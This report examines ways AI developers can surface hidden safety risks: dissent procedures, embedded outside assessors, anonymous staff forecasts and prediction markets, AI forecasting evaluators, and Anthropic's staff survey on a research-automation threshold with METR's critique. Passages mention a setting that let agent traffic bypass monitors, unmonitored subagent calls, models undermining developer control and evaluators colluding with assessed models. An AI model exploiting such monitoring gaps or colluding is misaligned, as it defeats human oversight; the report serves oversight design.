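Under the NRC's procedure, someone new has to examine the substance of an expert's objection and reply in writing, though the objection doesn't automatically suspend the agency's decision. An outvoted expert at an AI developer usually has no comparable right. OpenAI's review of an AI safety concern checks that the right people made the decision with adequate information, and the GPT-4o launch might have passed that review.

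The NRC's procedure for reviewing staff objections has a mixed record. In the early 1990s an NRC engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, objected to new rules for deciding when reactor operators had to repair cracked steam generator tubes. An expert subcommittee reported on his objection in 2001. It found merit in some of his technical arguments and called for more work on them, but concluded that the rules could still protect the public. The review helped improve the agency's understanding, but it came about ten years after he raised the issue.

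In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He wanted the plant shut down until its owner proved that the equipment could withstand the shaking. The panel disagreed, and a senior official rejected his appeal in September 2014. The NRC published the file, so outside engineers could judge the arguments. A fair panel will sometimes reject an objection, so his case doesn't show that the procedure failed.

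In 2016, seven engineers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bypassed the agency's internal process for formal disagreement. They petitioned it as private citizens, through a process open to anyone, to make reactor operators fix a weakness in their electrical systems. They evidently thought a public petition would be more effective. The NRC has also found, in its research on reprisals, that some employees believe voicing a formal disagreement harmed their careers.

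An AI developer would have to make the procedure much faster, because NRC reviews take months and a developer may decide on a launch in days. A workable version might let any member of the Safety Advisory Group, or any expert who tested the model, file a two-page objection. Three people from outside the launch team, one of them chosen by the objector, would reply within five working days, and the board's committee would receive both documents before the launch. Under this procedure, the testers in April 2025 would have had to explain what felt wrong about GPT-4o, and someone would have had to explain why a user trial was enough to answer them.

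### Specialists with a different employer

A developer can also make a panel less dependent on executives by bringing in experts they don't employ. Embedded assessors belong to an outside evaluation group but work inside the developer, with nearly as much access as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares them to the resident inspectors whom American regulators station at nuclear plants and large banks.

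The first trials found faults that the developer's own experts had missed. At Anthropic in March 2026, METR's David Rein found that changing one setting could relabel an AI agent's traffic so that it bypassed the company's monitors. METR also found that calls made by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, were not monitored. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours. METR reported that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems, which is a strong argument for working on site.

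The second trial was more constrained. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, after planning for two. They couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

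In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a longer arrangement with METR. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, which Anthropic can't veto but can require METR to redact for certain sensitive details. Anthropic also accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

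An evaluator can depend on a developer financially without owning shares in it. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. Anthropic conceded that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluators. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a finding that frightened customers away from AI could hurt its business. METR, a nonprofit, has less of that problem, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company.

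The terms OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups. Apollo Research has six people there for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a separate test of its monitors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

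The fourth, Goodfire, will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A group that a developer might buy can have a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even after refusing one approach.

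Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and isn't on a pre-approved list.

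That condition makes the arrangement of little use to an engineer who wants to mention a skipped test in confidence. She would have to let the company know she was talking to an assessor, a month after OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. Even if she is on the list, Apollo can't publish what she tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

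Some of these limits are defensible. An employee may pass on a rumour or reveal a trade secret that has nothing to do with safety, and a published accusation is hard to take back. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo also kept the important right to disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and to explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

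Publication comes too late for some dangers. An assessor who finds that the monitors do not cover half the agents in a training run needs someone who can stop the run that week. Charnock and colleagues set out four options. The first is to have no agreed route, as seems to have been the case in METR's first trial, so assessors tell the developer and hope that it acts. The second is to report to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's RSO, who would be formally accountable for the response. The third is to take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and the fourth is to take exceptional ones to a government agency.

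The paper recommends that developers let assessors report to the senior employee and the oversight body now, and add the government route for cases where both have failed. Each route has a drawback. The RSO may have approved the training run that the assessor wants to stop, and an oversight body of part-time directors may not meet for weeks. Government officials may have the power to order a halt, but a developer that invites assessors voluntarily could stop inviting them if it expects them to call the authorities.

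The agreement could deal with part of this by naming a director who must be reachable within a day and defining which findings go straight to that person. Charnock and colleagues don't specify which findings should. One could be that a safeguard described in the company's latest risk report isn't working, since the executives who approved the report relied on that safeguard. An assessor could establish this without having to prove that the fault had caused harm.

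## Can anonymous forecasts reveal risks that staff do not report?

Hotlines, expert panels and outside assessors depend on somebody deciding to speak up. Suppose an engineer suspects that the company's monitors fail to record some of the AI agents in a training run. She has no proof and a friend built the monitors, so she would never file a report. But if the company asked everyone near the project how likely a five-day inspection was to find such a gap, she might answer 20 percent. She could do that without accusing anyone, and the pooled forecast would include no names.

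A forecasting round also puts the question to each person directly, so the engineer can't assume that a colleague has already answered it. It does less for staff who keep quiet because they think reporting is pointless rather than because they are afraid. They will answer carelessly, or stop answering, if they never see the forecasts lead to any change.

Forecasts are usually anonymous only to management, because rewarding accurate forecasters requires someone to know who made each forecast. The company should therefore leave the names with an outside organization that managers can't question.

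### A score that rewards honesty

The simplest way to collect anonymous forecasts is a poll with a scoring rule, such as the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20 percent scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't.

Suppose the engineer believes the probability is 20 percent but considers saying 5 percent, which sounds more loyal. Saying 20 percent gives her an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Saying 5 percent gives her 0.2 × 0.9025 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.1825, which is worse. In general, a person who believes q and says p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Her answer doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if she says what she believes.

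Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. It works only if she cares about her average score. A company can easily undermine it by rewarding only the best forecaster, because moderate answers then rarely win and people gamble on extreme ones. *Hanson's Automated Market Maker* (Berg and Proebsting, 2009) describes how Microsoft instead converted winnings into raffle tickets, so that every extra point improved a person's chances equally. Traders were frustrated when someone with a small balance won, so Microsoft sometimes added a smaller prize for the top trader.

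### How a market arrives at a probability

If a winning share in a prediction market pays 1, someone who thinks the event is 20 percent likely should buy at prices below 0.20 and sell at prices above it. In a small company she may find nobody to trade with. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, solved this problem with the logarithmic market scoring rule, under which a computer program always offers to buy or sell and adjusts the price after each trade. If traders hold y shares in "yes" and n shares in "no", the price of "yes" is:

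e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The liquidity parameter b determines how hard the price is to move. A trade costs whatever it adds to b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 50 percent. The engineer buys 100 "yes" shares. The cost expression rises from 69.3 to 131.3, so she pays about 62, and the price rises to about 73 percent. If the event happens, she collects 100 and gains 38, and if it doesn't, she loses her 62. If she thinks the probability is 73 percent, she should stop buying, because another share would cost more than she expects it to pay. With b at 1,000, the same purchase would raise the price only to 52.5 percent.

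Her gain of 38 is 100 times the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.50, and her loss of 62 is 100 times the logarithm of 0.27/0.50. In effect, the rule scores her on how much she improved the market's estimate, which makes it a proper scoring rule that many people share. On a yes-or-no question that starts at 50 percent, the company can lose at most b × ln 2, which is $69 in this example if each winning share pays a dollar.

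In a prediction market, traders can see the price and correct it within minutes, but a nervous employee can also copy it. A poll that hides its results until everyone has answered is slower but probably collects more independent opinions.

### What companies found when they tried it

Staff at Siemens seem to have known that a project would be late when the official plan still showed it finishing on time. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) describes an experiment, published by Ortner in 1998, in which a few dozen employees bet real money on a software deadline. The market prices implied that the company would definitely miss the deadline, while its usual planning tools suggested that it could still meet it.

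Microsoft ran prediction markets on when its products would ship. Berg (2007), in *Prediction Markets at Microsoft*, calls them "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so". The date with the highest price was usually right, and when it wasn't, the right date was usually next to it. Berg worked in the group that ran the markets, and he concedes that there wasn't enough data to score them properly. He also found it "very easy to make an accurate forecast but alienate decision makers". He reports that some markets undermined managers and that Microsoft closed one of those early.

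*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) provides the most detailed evidence. It uses trading records from Google, Ford and a large producer of basic materials to compare early market prices with what experts at the same companies expected at about the same time.

| | Google | Ford | Third firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
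| Who could trade | All staff | Staff in relevant departments | Hand-picked staff |
| What the experts had produced | Ranges for demand, such as the number of Gmail users | Official weekly sales forecasts | Ranges or midpoints for economic figures |
| Market's squared error compared with the experts' | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

Only Ford had a formal expert forecast for comparison, and a difference as large as the one found there would arise by chance about one time in ten. The experts at the other two companies were colleagues who had helped set up the questions, and they may not have tried as hard as a professional forecaster would.

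Employees who traded in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about the company. The bias was worst in markets on whether projects would finish on schedule, where prices for the good outcome were about 24 percentage points too high after the researchers allowed for other pricing errors. Staff who worked on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success. Other knowledgeable employees bet against them and pushed the price back, and by the end of the period the bias had essentially disappeared. After Google's share price rose 2 percent, prices in the internal markets were 3 to 4 percentage points more favourable to the company. The published version of the study, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), calls optimism at Google the most notable inefficiency in the data.

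An AI developer should expect the same optimistic bias when it asks a safety team whether its own safeguards will hold. If people lean towards optimism, their low estimate of the danger is weak reassurance, but a high one deserves a lot of attention. Ford's employees, for example, overrated many of the car features that they traded on. Some features still did badly in the trading, and Ford announced that it had dropped an in-car vacuum and a branded bike carrier as a result.

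Google also changed a decision because of its prediction market. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and traders had bet heavily that it would not succeed. A senior manager joked at a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google then revised its plans for the team and met the hiring goal that quarter.

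Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management closed or restricted a prediction market after traders forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a high-profile debacle. The executives may already have known about the problems and not wanted the whole staff to know. They may also have worried about creating inside information that could affect the share price. Google ran no markets on its advertising revenue for that reason.

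### Why the markets faded

Most corporate prediction markets ended without a scandal. Google's first ran from 2005 to 2007, according to Google Cloud. *Mantic Monday*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that it ended because its founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it. In 2020, amid the uncertainty of the pandemic, a group of employees started another, called Gleangen. It has collected more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 staff. Any employee can post a question there, but this usually goes badly because few people can write a question with an objective answer.

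Hewlett-Packard seems to have stopped using its prediction market when a collaboration with academics ended. Yagudin and colleagues are more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why they do, and they advise most companies not to start one. They also warn that academics who study the markets have an incentive to make them look promising.

Weak demand is probably part of the explanation. In *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint* (2007), Hanson, who invented the scoring rule, called the shipping-date markets a "big win" and was struck by how little interest they attracted. He suggested that staff quote early dates because bosses take an ambitious date as a sign of ability. Managers who benefit from that habit have little use for an accurate date. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) also questions the demand for forecasts from public markets, which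 may be used only by the bettors themselves.

A developer would therefore need someone who wants the forecast even when it is awkward, such as the board's safety committee. Berg likewise concluded that a prediction market needs a senior sponsor, because it may have to run despite resistance from middle managers.

### From deadlines to dangers

There is no known public account of a frontier AI developer running scored, anonymous forecasts of its own safety risks. The closest known example is Anthropic's survey of 16 staff about a danger threshold, but they were judging an existing model rather than forecasting a later event. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, keeps most of Gleangen's questions secret, so some could be about AI safety. For now, the case for using forecasts this way is based mainly on companies' experience forecasting sales and deadlines, where results arrive every week or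 quarter.

Forecasts of rare catastrophes are hard to check against outcomes. Suppose one group of employees puts the probability of a disaster at 2 percent a year and another puts it at 0.2 percent. The chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is 82 percent if the first group is right and 98 percent if the second is, so a decade without one would hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates.

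The Brier score also does little to discourage lying about rare events. An employee who believes 2 percent and says 0.2 percent raises her expected penalty by only about 0.0003, roughly a seventieth of the penalty for saying 5 percent when she believes 20. A logarithmic rule discourages the first lie more because it responds to the ratio between the two probabilities. Under that rule, the first lie's penalty is about a fifth of the second's. But no rule can pay the winners of a bet on human extinction, and *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* (2026) questions whether a market can price an outcome that kills all the traders.

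The usual approach is to ask forecasters about proxies, which are less serious events that happen more often. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, suggests asking about security incidents short of disaster, signs that a model can copy itself, and unreleased models' test scores. Proxies help identify who forecasts well, but someone who predicts test scores accurately may have no special insight into sabotage. A proxy is more useful if it is a step toward the disaster. A gap in monitoring is an example, because an AI agent would need one to do harm unobserved.

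### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose staff put the probability of a security incident this quarter at 40 percent. The company repairs the weakness in response, and no incident follows. The staff who gave the warning get a Brier score of 0.16, while a colleague who said 5 percent gets 0.0025, where lower is better. If this happens often, complacent forecasters will appear to be the most accurate.

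Microsoft's managers had the opposite worry, that a market predicting delay would bring the delay about.

The organizer can deal with part of this by asking a conditional question: how likely is an incident if the company launches the model with its present safeguards? If the company changes the safeguards, the organizer cancels all the bets. Hanson's program can handle such bets. But the company will score only the warnings it chose to ignore. It presumably had some reason to ignore them, perhaps a reassuring test result that the forecasters hadn't seen, so the scored warnings will look worse than the ones that prompted a repair would have.

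It is better to ask employees about something that is already true or false. The company could save a copy of its monitoring system on 1 February and ask whether inspectors will find an unrecorded agent in that copy. It could repair the live system the same afternoon without affecting the answer. The question resolves within weeks, so the company can score the forecasts. It should inspect some systems at random as well as those with the highest forecasts. Otherwise no one will test the low forecasts, and an employee could answer 2 percent every time without being shown to be wrong.

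### Who said 59 percent?

In a small group, a pooled forecast can reveal what one person said. Suppose eight employees make a forecast and the average is 10 percent. A manager who knows that seven of them said 3 percent can work out that the eighth said 59 percent. Reporting the median, 3 percent, would hide the eighth employee's forecast, but it would also hide her concern, and she may be the only one who has looked at the monitors.

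A live market can make an anonymous forecaster easier to identify, because everyone can see if the price jumps ten minutes after an engineer leaves a meeting. In a market that General Electric ran, any trader could read the log of transactions.

A developer could anonymously ask 40 people from several teams how likely a risk is and show nobody the results until the poll closes. It could then publish how many answers fell into each range. If 35 people say 5 percent and five say 60 percent, the median is 5 percent and the average is about 12 percent. Either figure alone would hide the most important result, that five people seem to know something the others don't.

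The forecasters should also sit in different places. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other made strongly correlated trades, so 40 answers from one floor may contain only a handful of independent opinions. None of this helps much when only three or four people in the company understand the question, because no way of pooling their answers can both hide who they are and pass on what they know.

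### Getting from a number to an inquiry

The organizer can show investigators where to look by asking narrower questions, such as whether the gap is in the agents' network traffic or in their subagents' calls. Forecasters can also add anonymous comments, and the company can pay for good ones. For a tournament on jobs and automation, the forecasting website Metaculus set aside $5,000 of the $35,000 in prizes for high-quality comments. The outside organization that holds the names could ask the five people who said 60 percent follow-up questions without identifying them to the company.

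The company should decide in advance what forecasts will make it act. For example, it might inspect whenever at least five forecasters give a probability of 50 percent or more. Five employees who want to slow the company down could force an inspection every month by answering 90 percent. If the inspectors keep finding nothing, those five will build up poor forecasting scores, and the outside organization can give their answers less weight without naming them. The company will have carried out a few needless five-day inspections, but they won't have delayed any launch.

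### Shares and secrets

Staff may also understate risks in their forecasts to protect the company. Google's prizes worked out at $25 to $100 a quarter for each active trader. An AI researcher with $1 million in company shares loses $10,000 if news of a safety problem lowers their value by 1 percent, so a prize of that size won't outweigh her interest in good news. But she has little to gain by lying, because with 200 forecasters, answering 5 percent instead of 20 lowers the average by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

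A few determined people can still distort a market. In the General Electric market, employees traded shares in research ideas, and the top ideas could win funding. *Examining Trader Behavior in Idea Markets* (2009) reports that one idea's proposer accounted for 72 percent of the trading in it. Several proposers sold everything else they held to buy more of their own idea.

General Electric's traders had little reason to bet against a bad idea if its proposer could keep the price up, because the company valued each share at its average price over the last days of trading, not by whether the idea later succeeded. At Google, bets were settled by whether projects met their deadlines, so employees who bet against an overconfident team could expect to profit. A question about a disaster that never comes is closer to General Electric's case, which is another reason to prefer questions that an inspection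 can settle.

Forecasts can also leak secrets. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes suspicious bets, some worth about $3, on a small public market before the release of a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. An employee who sees the company's internal forecasts could use them to bet much larger sums on a public market. American authorities have begun to pursue such trades. Stanford (2026) describes the arrest of a Special Forces soldier who used classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president and made over $400,000. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026), the enforcement director of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission calls it a "myth" that insider trading rules don't apply to prediction markets.

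This also weakens the suggestion in the forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency* that public markets could show outsiders what is happening inside AI labs. Staff would have to provide that information through trades that might get them prosecuted. An internal forecast is different because the company asks its own employees what they know. The company can ban them from betting elsewhere and show the full results to the board at once and to the rest of the staff a few weeks later.

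### Forecasters that aren't employees

In June 2026, Abaluck published a proposal to forecast risk from labs' internal records without asking their staff. A government agency or its contractor would build several AI forecasting systems, which he calls evaluators, and give them read-only access to every frontier lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the lab carried on as planned. If the combined estimate crossed a threshold, regulators would step in, most naturally by pausing further development. The lab could resume once the estimated danger of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a set period.

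He defines the events precisely enough to settle a bet. One example is whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by 1 June 2029 if OpenAI deploys a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced safeguards. The incident counts only if access to the model was a substantial cause. He leaves the thresholds for action mostly open, but considers a 10 percent risk of extinction within a year high enough to require immediate action.

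Evaluators could read logs that no employee has time for, and they have no career or shares to protect. They would give regulators sealed explanations along with the numbers, so an investigator would know where to start. To keep the labs' secrets, they would run in secure environments with no outbound network access.

But they would miss anything nobody had written down, which may include the engineer's suspicion about her friend's monitors. If employees know that their notes could help to halt the company's work, some will discuss awkward subjects in person instead. Abaluck would punish wilful concealment with fines, loss of permission to train models or criminal charges, but a regulator can't easily prove that an engineer had a doubt she never recorded. The evaluators might also collude with the models they assess. To prevent this, Abaluck would use models from several sources and hide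 from the labs which ones they were, though models that learned from similar data could still share blind spots.

The proposal also depends on how well AI systems forecast. Abaluck's analysis of public test results found that the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters, who have a record of exceptional accuracy. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), also from Astral Codex Ten, reports that on Metaculus in May 2026, standard models were approaching the combined forecast of the site's users but remained well short of its professionals. Systems built specially for forecasting were about nine months ahead of standard models. The gap is closing, and these comparisons don't include the advantage of inside access. Abaluck wants to test first whether evaluators with that access can beat outsiders at predicting release dates and test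 scores. A developer could run this test on its own files without waiting for a law.

### Paying staff to trade

Abaluck also suggests that labs run internal markets and give employees money that they must use to trade. He builds on *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh, 2026), which instead proposes that AI labs, large technology companies and philanthropists sponsor public markets on AI's capabilities and on employment and wages in particular occupations. Sponsors would pay people who make trading easier, for example by offering to buy and sell at similar prices, while traders would risk their own money.

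Such markets might help a student choose a career, but they wouldn't reveal a gap in a company's monitors, as Abaluck's version could. Making everyone trade also improves anonymity, because taking part no longer suggests that an employee is worried.

Fradkin and colleagues list four requirements for a workable contract. Anyone must be able to check the result, the measure must stay the same for the life of the contract, traders must be unable to manipulate the outcome, and enough people must care about the question. A contract on the number of safety incidents at a lab could easily fail the second and third requirements, because the company could change its definition of an incident, and an employee with a large bet on a security breach could cause one by leaving a server open.

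Having an outside inspector examine a copy of the system saved before betting starts removes most of the danger that staff will tamper with the system to win their bets. The company would still have to bar anyone who had planted a fault beforehand and so knew what the inspector would find. A limit of perhaps $100 per person would leave little to gain from such fraud, but most staff would then have far more money in the company's shares than in their forecasts.

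## What happened when Anthropic surveyed its staff about a danger threshold?

In February 2026, Anthropic based a formal judgement about the danger of one of its models largely on a survey of 16 employees. The survey wasn't anonymous, and nobody scored the answers against a later result. It is still the best-documented case of a frontier developer using staff estimates in a risk decision, because Anthropic published the answers and METR published a critique.

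### Why a survey carried so much weight

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company worries that such models could speed up AI progress so much that its methods of assessing risk stop working.

Anthropic had tried to rule this out with automated tests, since a model that failed research tasks suited to a new hire couldn't replace one. But Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. One task was to speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. On another set of research tasks it scored 0.61, and Anthropic would have ruled the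 threshold out if the score had been below 0.6.

Once the model passed these tests, Anthropic had none left that could show it was unable to do a researcher's job, which involves vague problems that last for weeks. But passing didn't prove that the model could do the job, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey.

Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether there was a more than 50 percent chance that better scaffolding and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users. This time Anthropic also recruited from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because heavy users' jobs may be unusually easy to automate, but it recognized that people who rarely use a model can't judge it well.

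Anthropic did not set a number of positive answers that would count as crossing the threshold. It expected that a model past the threshold would get many positive answers, from most or all of the company's research areas. The Responsible Scaling Officer weighed the answers alongside written comments about the model's strengths and faults.

### How five became none

Eleven people said that replacement was unlikely within three months. Three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of these five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one; some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The final count was zero out of 16.

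Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, gave only the final result: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The report rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". Readers had to consult the system card to learn that almost a third of respondents had first answered differently.

METR (2026) reported in May that even the final count was wrong, because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. One of the five never directly answered the question when the company followed up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true. But METR pointed out that, after follow-up, the accurate result was 15 people who put the chance below 50 percent and one who gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. The error is small,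 but the missing answer was from someone who had initially raised a concern.

A different survey result might not have changed the launch much. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to meet a security standard that it already applied to Opus 4.6, and to explain in writing how it was controlling the risks from a model with harmful goals. Anthropic had already promised to write such a report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, partly to avoid depending on this kind of subjective judgement. That was sensible, because managers have less reason to hope for a particular answer if the protections apply whatever staff say. The survey mattered more in the risk report, where it was the main support for "very low".

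### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. One of the most serious was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45 percent, which nobody would call "very low", would have given the same result as 16 who each put it at 1 percent. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people enter any percentage.

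METR also thought the wording could nudge staff towards reassuring answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is a stricter level of safeguards), and it opened by telling staff that their answers were a main input on ruling that level out or in. The label on the table containing the crucial question described capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Telling respondents what a survey is for is reasonable, but that label comes close to suggesting an answer. METR rated this a minor issue and recommended more neutral wording.

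METR was also sceptical that people can answer survey questions like these accurately, having run randomized trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity. It especially doubted their guesses about what better tools might get out of a model they had barely used. The Anthropic staff's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 increased their own productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent. Differences between their jobs must explain some of that spread, but it is hard to believe they explain all of it.

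Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because progress could speed up enormously without AI fully replacing any researcher. This could happen if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development.

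METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. By then, the three months in the survey question were nearly up, so the 11 people who first answered "unlikely" seem to have been right. But Anthropic didn't have most of that evidence when it made its decision. If METR had judged by the risk report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

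METR did this work under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. The company neither blocked the review nor removed anything from it.

### What 16 answers can support

If none of 16 randomly chosen technical staff at Anthropic believe a model has crossed the threshold, up to about 17 percent of all technical staff could still believe it has, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. In a company with 1,000 technical staff, that would be 170 people. If 17 percent did believe it, each person surveyed would have an 83 percent chance of not believing it, so the chance of finding no believers among 16 would be 0.83 to the 16th power, or about 5 percent. With a larger share of believers, the chance would be lower still.

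The general formula for the upper limit, when nobody in a random sample of n people disagrees, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit would fall to 5 percent if Anthropic surveyed 59 people and all of them answered no, and to 1 percent if it surveyed 299 with the same result. A company of Anthropic's size could easily survey 59 people.

The first set of answers is uncertain too. Five out of 16 is 31 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 59 percent, so most staff could have thought the threshold was within reach. The apparent consensus came from the conversations afterwards.

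These figures make the survey look more reliable than it is, because Anthropic didn't choose the 16 at random. They also measure only how many people hold a view, not how likely it is to be right. If the two people who said "already possible" worked in an area where the model now did most of the work, they might have known something the other 14 didn't. Anthropic's expectation of positive answers from most areas makes sense for a threshold about replacing researchers generally, but it also means that a well-informed minority would never be enough.

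### Should a company question the people who worry?

The company has good reason to go back to respondents. A person who thinks the model can't manage a week-long task, even with help, probably doesn't think it can replace a researcher. She may have taken "replacement" to mean that it could write most of a junior colleague's code. If nobody asks her, the company records her misunderstanding as a warning and may spend time investigating a danger that no one sees.

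Following up only with worried respondents can skew the result, because people can misread a question in either direction. Suppose that three of the five worried respondents had set the threshold too low, and two of the 11 unworried ones had set it too high, perhaps because they imagined replacing a senior scientist. The company would count four worried people if it cleared up every misunderstanding, but only two if it contacted just the original five. METR listed the selective follow-up among the features that could make the model look less capable than staff believed.

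It also feared that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. But people can change their answers even when the person asking applies no pressure. An engineer who gets a direct message about her answer learns that it stood out and that someone knows she gave it. If she isn't quite sure of her view, the easiest reply is that she had something else in mind, and she may tick "unlikely" next time.

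A two-way anonymous tool, like the ones developers use for hotlines, would let the company ask a respondent what she meant without learning who she is. A company could also have an outsider question every respondent, or equal numbers of worried and unworried ones. Contacting all of them is easy when there are only 16. The company should publish the original answers next to the revised ones, as Anthropic did in the system card but not in the risk report.

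### The surveys before and after

Anthropic had surveyed staff about earlier models too. The system card for Opus 4.5 included a survey of internal model use, and Anthropic already warned then that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out. The next survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic asked 18 people and did not follow up with any of them.

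| | Opus 4.6, first answers | Opus 4.6, after follow-up | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already a replacement | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Could be one within three months | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 | 13 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 18 |

Anthropic suspected that a "clarifying dialogue" would have lowered the numbers for Mythos Preview, as it had for Opus 4.6. That is plausible, but the Opus 4.6 dialogue involved only people who had given worrying answers, so it could hardly have raised the numbers. Anthropic did at least publish the Mythos Preview answers as staff gave them.

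Oddly, the share of worried respondents was lower for the stronger model, at 28 percent compared with 31. With samples this small, the survey could easily miss a real increase. Staff may also demand more of a "replacement" as they get used to better models, which would make the survey a poor way to detect an approaching threshold.

By then Anthropic had redefined the threshold. A model would now cross it if it could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The second condition covers METR's point about partial automation. The first is much harder to meet than replacing one new hire, so five positive answers to the old question were weaker evidence that the model had crossed the new threshold.

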